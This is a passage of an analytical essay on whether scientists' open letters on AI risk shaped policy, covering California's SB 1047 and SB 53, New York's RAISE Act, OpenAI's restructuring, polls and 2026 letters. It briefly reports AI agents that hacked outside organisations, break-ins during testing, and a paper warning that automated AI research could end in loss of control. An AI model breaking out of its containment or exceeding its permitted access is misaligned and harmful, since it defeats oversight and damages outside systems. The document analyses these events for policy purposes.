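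The bill also divided companies from their staff. On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that the signatories included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI that spring, and Hinton, a former Google employee who had already signed the professors' letter. The signatures of current OpenAI, Google and Meta employees are the most telling, because they were contradicting their employers.

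### The veto

In May, before the fight became bitter, Newsom said at an event that it was important to respond to AI inventors like Hinton who insist that regulation is needed. But he also warned legislators not to "chase a shiny object".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He rejected the bill for three main reasons. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. And it wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

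The message names no scientist on either side. But the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the same day, lists Li first among three experts who would help design California's guardrails, along with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. So Newsom had listened to eminent scientists and chosen the one who agreed with him, or at least the one whose advice was easier to follow.

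Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Governor Newsom wanted SB 1047 to go both further and less far. It also said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, so any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was absurd. But experts can write a law on thin evidence. A better answer would have been that nobody can collect data on AI catastrophes before one happens, but companies can test what their models are able to do. SB 1047 would have required those tests, which would have produced some of the evidence Newsom said he was waiting for.

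Lofgren, in contrast, congratulated Newsom and repeated that any rules should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats.

### SB 53

In June 2025, Li's group published its report, which the California Governor's Office (2025) called groundbreaking. Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

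| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, and a weak one could count against a company in court | Required, and the company must publish it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer employees qualify |
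| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check or stop companies. An earlier draft would have restored independent audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed them shortly before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

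The new law also casts doubt on the first reason Newsom gave for his veto. Its main duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it too leaves out small, specialised models. Newsom was evidently willing to accept a law based on size, so his main objection was probably to what SB 1047 required of the big companies.

This time the state did cite scientists. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits a report by "world-leading AI academics". It also quotes Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, who wrote that the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. However, SB 53 does not require audits, so outsiders have limited means of verification.

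Anthropic supported SB 53, while other technology companies repeated that such rules belonged to the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic said California had created a strong framework, and that the company called the requirements "practical safeguards" that make official what many developers already do voluntarily. This is good evidence for the modest theory about what incumbents want. A law requiring what a company already does costs it almost nothing and stops competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. SB 53 mostly leaves start-ups alone, so it does little to shut them out.

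Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig also backed another Californian bill that year. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have set up a voluntary system in which independent bodies test AI models. In a letter published by the non-profit Fathom, they and other signatories called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". In *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, McNerney's office promoted an article that presented the letter as a sign that milder proposals were winning over opponents of SB 1047. The bill didn't pass that year, despite its famous supporters and mild demands.

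### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill closer to SB 1047. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hinton and Bengio supported it.

Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December, then proposed replacing most of the bill's text with language from California's law. The version she and the legislature agreed on dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual deadline, and added an office to oversee the companies. Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 therefore weakened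 New York's law too, because the milder bill that replaced SB 1047 became its model.

The industry's response again counts against the idea that incumbents want strict rules. That summer Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured tighter AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was now running for Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the law after Hochul softened it.

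### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to let employees speak about the dangers of AI. They were asking for much less than a law on AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter, which mentions human extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI.

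Its signatories asked companies to promise not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

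The best-known signatory was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring. He told The Markup that he had seen a violation of the company's safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Readers can understand this complaint without sharing his view that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction.

Before the letter came out, OpenAI had dropped one of the practices the letter attacked, mostly because of press coverage. Vox had reported in May that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares worth up to millions of dollars.

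There is a stronger case that this letter influenced legislation. Shortly after it appeared, the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and legislators added them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the committee, said she had helped to add them because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled. She cited the insiders, who had described what they saw at work, and not the laureates who endorsed them. The Markup suggests several causes, including the Vox report and OpenAI's decision to disband a safety team, so it is impossible to say how much the letter contributed.

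SB 1047's whistleblower protections survived the bill's failure. Google, Meta and Microsoft had barely mentioned them in their long letters against the bill, and Lofgren supported them while opposing nearly everything else in it. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers even when no one has broken a law, as the thirteen had wanted. But it mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not be protected.

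### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a duty to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit stayed in control and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public mission alongside profit. The non-profit would get shares in the corporation and give up control.

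Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was already suing to stop the conversion, but he now ran a competitor, so a warning from him was easy to dismiss as commercial rivalry. Later that month the youth group Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, asked the court to accept a brief supporting his request to block the plan, and Hinton and Russell backed it. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed their own brief in April 2025, with Lessig as their lawyer. By then the judge had refused to halt the conversion while the case continued.

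That same month, Hinton, Russell, several former OpenAI employees and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz signed "Not For Private Gain", a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They asked the two officials to stop the plan and keep the non-profit in control.

The main argument for this request was legal, so it didn't depend on Hinton's knowledge of neural networks, and he has no special knowledge of charity law. A charity's directors can't simply sell off its purpose, even at a fair price, and OpenAI's purpose included control over a technology it considered dangerous. Officials could accept that argument without deciding how likely extinction was. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they already had the power to act without anyone winning a vote.

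Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, but he didn't mention the scientists. The attorneys general had been examining the plan for months, and their questions probably influenced the decision more than the signatures did, though the letter may have made it harder for them to approve the original plan quietly.

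The announcement left out many details. In August 2025 Hinton and more than a hundred others signed another letter calling on OpenAI to be open about what it was doing. They asked, among other things, whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission before profit and whether it would keep the caps on investors' returns.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, after reaching agreements with both attorneys general. The signatories got much of what they had asked for on control, but very little on money. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders. But the caps on investors' returns are gone, and the foundation, which was once supposed to receive all profits above those caps, now owns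 about 26% of the company. The same people fill almost every seat on both boards, so the foundation's power over the company depends on their willingness to overrule their own decisions.

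## Whether the letters changed public opinion and policy

Organisers of open letters hope to change what politicians can say about AI without being laughed at, what the public believes, and what governments do. Any one of these can change without the others. For example, a president can talk about extinction but do nothing about it, or a government can regulate AI while most voters are worried about something else.

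### What officials said after the 2023 letters

US senators received the pause letter coldly when it came up at an April 2023 Armed Services Committee hearing on military AI, which Brandon Gorrell described in *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", and all three witnesses agreed. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND Corporation, called a pause "close to impossible" and didn't see how the country would use one. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir said a pause would only cede the advantage to an adversary.

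Although Matheny rejected a pause, he wanted the government to license AI development and stop companies from freely sharing large models, which would have restricted them for much longer than six months. The Democrat Joe Manchin asked all three witnesses to send recommendations for regulation within 30 to 60 days.

Some senators found the idea of extinction harder to grasp than the idea of regulation. At another hearing, on 16 May, Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. CAIS published the extinction statement two weeks later, and in July Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee.

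The statement had its clearest effect in Europe. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded within a day or so by assuring people that the government was looking at the risk very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in October. Both leaders used the word "extinction" and credited it to experts. Sunak added that some experts thought it would never happen, and said people needn't lose sleep over it.

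Sunak already knew of the danger when the statement came out. He had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei six days earlier, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The statement gave him a respectable text to quote, but the company chiefs could have raised the subject with him without it.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but didn't mention extinction. UK officials prepared a discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, with comments from eight outside experts, including Bengio and Paul Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of claims about AI catastrophe.

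The summit also led to the international safety report that Bengio chairs. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the report's panel of 96 experts is modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change, and the first full report ran to 300 pages. The report is a lasting result, but the experts only summarise research and can't make companies do anything.

Some of the most prominent signatories were still dissatisfied. In May 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and others published a paper in *Science* to coincide with the next summit. The University of Oxford's press release about the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), included the sandwich-shop comparison that reappeared in the four professors' letter about SB 1047 that August.

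Dismissal of the risk has also continued in a new form. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported that President Trump had no concerns about extinction. Days later he called the risks of AI a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A list of eminent scientists is a good answer to someone who thinks no serious researcher is worried, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the worried people are conspirators, because that person will take more signatures as evidence of a larger conspiracy.

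### What the public believes

Climate researchers have tested whether people change their minds when they learn that experts agree on a claim. The theory is that people first correct their estimate of how many scientists accept the claim, then become more likely to accept it themselves, and then worry more and support action.

In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This improved participants' estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would take the same person to the 52nd or 54th percentile. Support for public action didn't detectably change.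 A second message, which added that most climate scientists consider the situation a crisis, worked no better.

If people respond to AI experts the same way, a letter will mostly change what they think experts believe. That is close to what CAIS said it wanted, but far short of new laws. The effect could be weaker for AI, because nobody can truthfully report 97% agreement about extinction. It could also be stronger, because most people had heard about climate change for decades before the experiment, while many had never thought about AI killing everyone.

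Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a common objection to the letters, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about the benefits of AI.

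The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but didn't make them less worried about present harms. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about other things. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on individual readers doesn't settle the whole complaint, because critics such as Kyunghyun Cho could have meant the attention of journalists and legislators, who have a limited number of front pages and committee hearings. The experiment also tested headlines, not signatures. To measure the effect of the names, a researcher could show half of a sample the 22-word statement alone and the other half the same statement with Hinton's and Bengio's names underneath.

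Polls show that concern about AI has risen, but not what caused the rise. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out during the rise, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. If the two letters caused much of the rise, later letters had no comparable effect on this question.

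Much of the 2026 polling is about data centres and electricity rates, which people can object to without thinking about superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their own area, a higher share than opposed nuclear plants. The low ranking of existential risk in the Seismic Foundation's research also matches what Hoes and Gilardi found.

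### The intelligence-explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the authors include Andrew Barto, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

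Unlike most open letters, the paper has an argument that readers can check, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises it. AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. Once the systems reach expert level, the copies could do the work of millions of researchers. They would help to build better successors, which would do more research, and years of progress might take months or less. People would have little time to check it. According to the paper, losing control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

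In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reports that the authors themselves consider such an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent it.

Those last tasks matter so much because people would still do them at their old pace. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would still take 74% as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 99% instantly, research would go 100 times as fast. The jump from 1% to 26% therefore matters less for its immediate effect than as a sign of how quickly the remaining work might be automated.

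The paper calls on governments to put auditors inside frontier AI companies and make the companies report how much of their research is automated. It also calls for the option of a speed limit on AI progress, international agreements to slow down if necessary, and emergency plans for a loss of control. These proposals are much more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, and Hinton and Bengio put their names to both documents.

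It is too soon to expect a law based on the paper, but some governments had already asked for similar measures. A week earlier, 22 leaders, including von der Leyen, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Mark Carney of Canada, had issued a joint statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability levels. No American or Chinese leader was among them, although the most capable models come from those two countries.

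By then Bengio could reach governments without a letter. On 23 September he spoke at a high-level UN Security Council meeting as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman, who also spoke, wanted a rapid reporting system too. Years of signing public warnings may have helped Bengio get invited to such meetings, but his scientific reputation and his work on the safety report probably mattered more.

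### The October letter on containment

About 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the letter of 13 October. They wanted developers to keep advanced models isolated from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. An international body would set the containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. According to Reuters, the signatories also wanted organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments. They warned that such incidents would otherwise become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure, Nichols reported.

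Four days before the letter came out, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. News reports of the letter included her remark, which makes it look like a rejection of the letter. She had also promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, has long campaigned for stricter rules, and this may affect its reporting.

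Virkkunen's confidence is open to question on the point that concerned the scientists. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) quotes her view that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and Uuk summarises *New York Times* reporting that the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. Joana Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts also doubted how far the EU's powers extend. The day after the letter, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission had been asking AI companies about their safety measures since August, so the letter didn't start that inquiry.

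The dates make it hard to credit the letter with much of what governments did that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | The European Commission asks more than 30 AI companies about safety and security | Dunya News |
| 21 September | 22 leaders call for shared incident reporting and propose exploring an international institution | President of the Republic of Finland |
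| By 30 September | Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggests an international "technology stability board" | Nichols |
| 11 October | The US lifts its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models | Reuters |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists publish their letter | Reuters |

Solomon's board would regulate the testing and release of models and have a way to report incidents, which is very close to what the scientists requested two weeks later. They may have hoped to strengthen an idea that some governments already liked. That is a sensible use of a letter, but it makes it hard to tell what the letter itself contributed.

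The closest thing to a later response came on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The scientists had asked for similar measures, but so had the 22 leaders in September, and Guterres had been urging governments to heed experts' warnings about AI since June 2023. The summit's formal call to action was mainly about investing in AI capacity in poorer countries.

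The US government was working against any such body. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that, before the December summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, Washington would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. An international institution could still set standards without American support, but it would struggle to inspect companies based in the United States.

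### Other reasons people started paying attention

The summer's break-ins are the most obvious rival explanation. They helped prompt the October letter and also gave governments a reason to act, so letters and government action would have appeared close together even if no official had read the letters. Better models also prompt both. In spring 2023, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all followed the release of GPT-4 within eleven weeks.

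Letters also tend to appear when people are already interested in AI. An organiser who waits for a frightening incident will get more signatures and press coverage. Comparing public concern before and after a letter therefore can't, on its own, separate the letter's effect from that of other events at the time.

Public anger about data centres also made politicians more receptive. Lichtenberg reports that most people came to oppose them in February and March 2026, and that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. By September, politicians who voiced worries about AI were speaking to voters who already distrusted the industry. Senator Ted Cruz, who two years earlier had treated AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation from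 Anthropic.

Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning had an effect that Hinton's in 2023 did not, although Coxon was a young researcher with no famous prize. If eminence were the main cause of public attention, Hinton's warning should have had the greater effect. The comparison is imperfect because Hinton spoke through newspapers while Coxon's audience was on X, and because Coxon's readers had already had three years of warnings from Hinton and others.

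Lichtenberg also suggests that some of the alarm was self-reinforcing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. An open letter could help start one by giving every newspaper the same claim to report on the same day. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and which of several similar warnings spreads widely can depend on a small accident of timing.

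Because so many causes acted at once, the most useful evidence is a direct trace, such as a politician quoting a letter or naming its signatories. Sunak's and von der Leyen's 2023 speeches are good examples. The September 2026 call is more ambiguous. The 22 leaders mentioned the break-ins first, and then wrote that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that AI could outpace people's ability to manage it. They might never have issued the call without the break-ins, but if scientists and executives had not warned them, they might have agreed with Yann LeCun that the break-ins were ordinary engineering failures.
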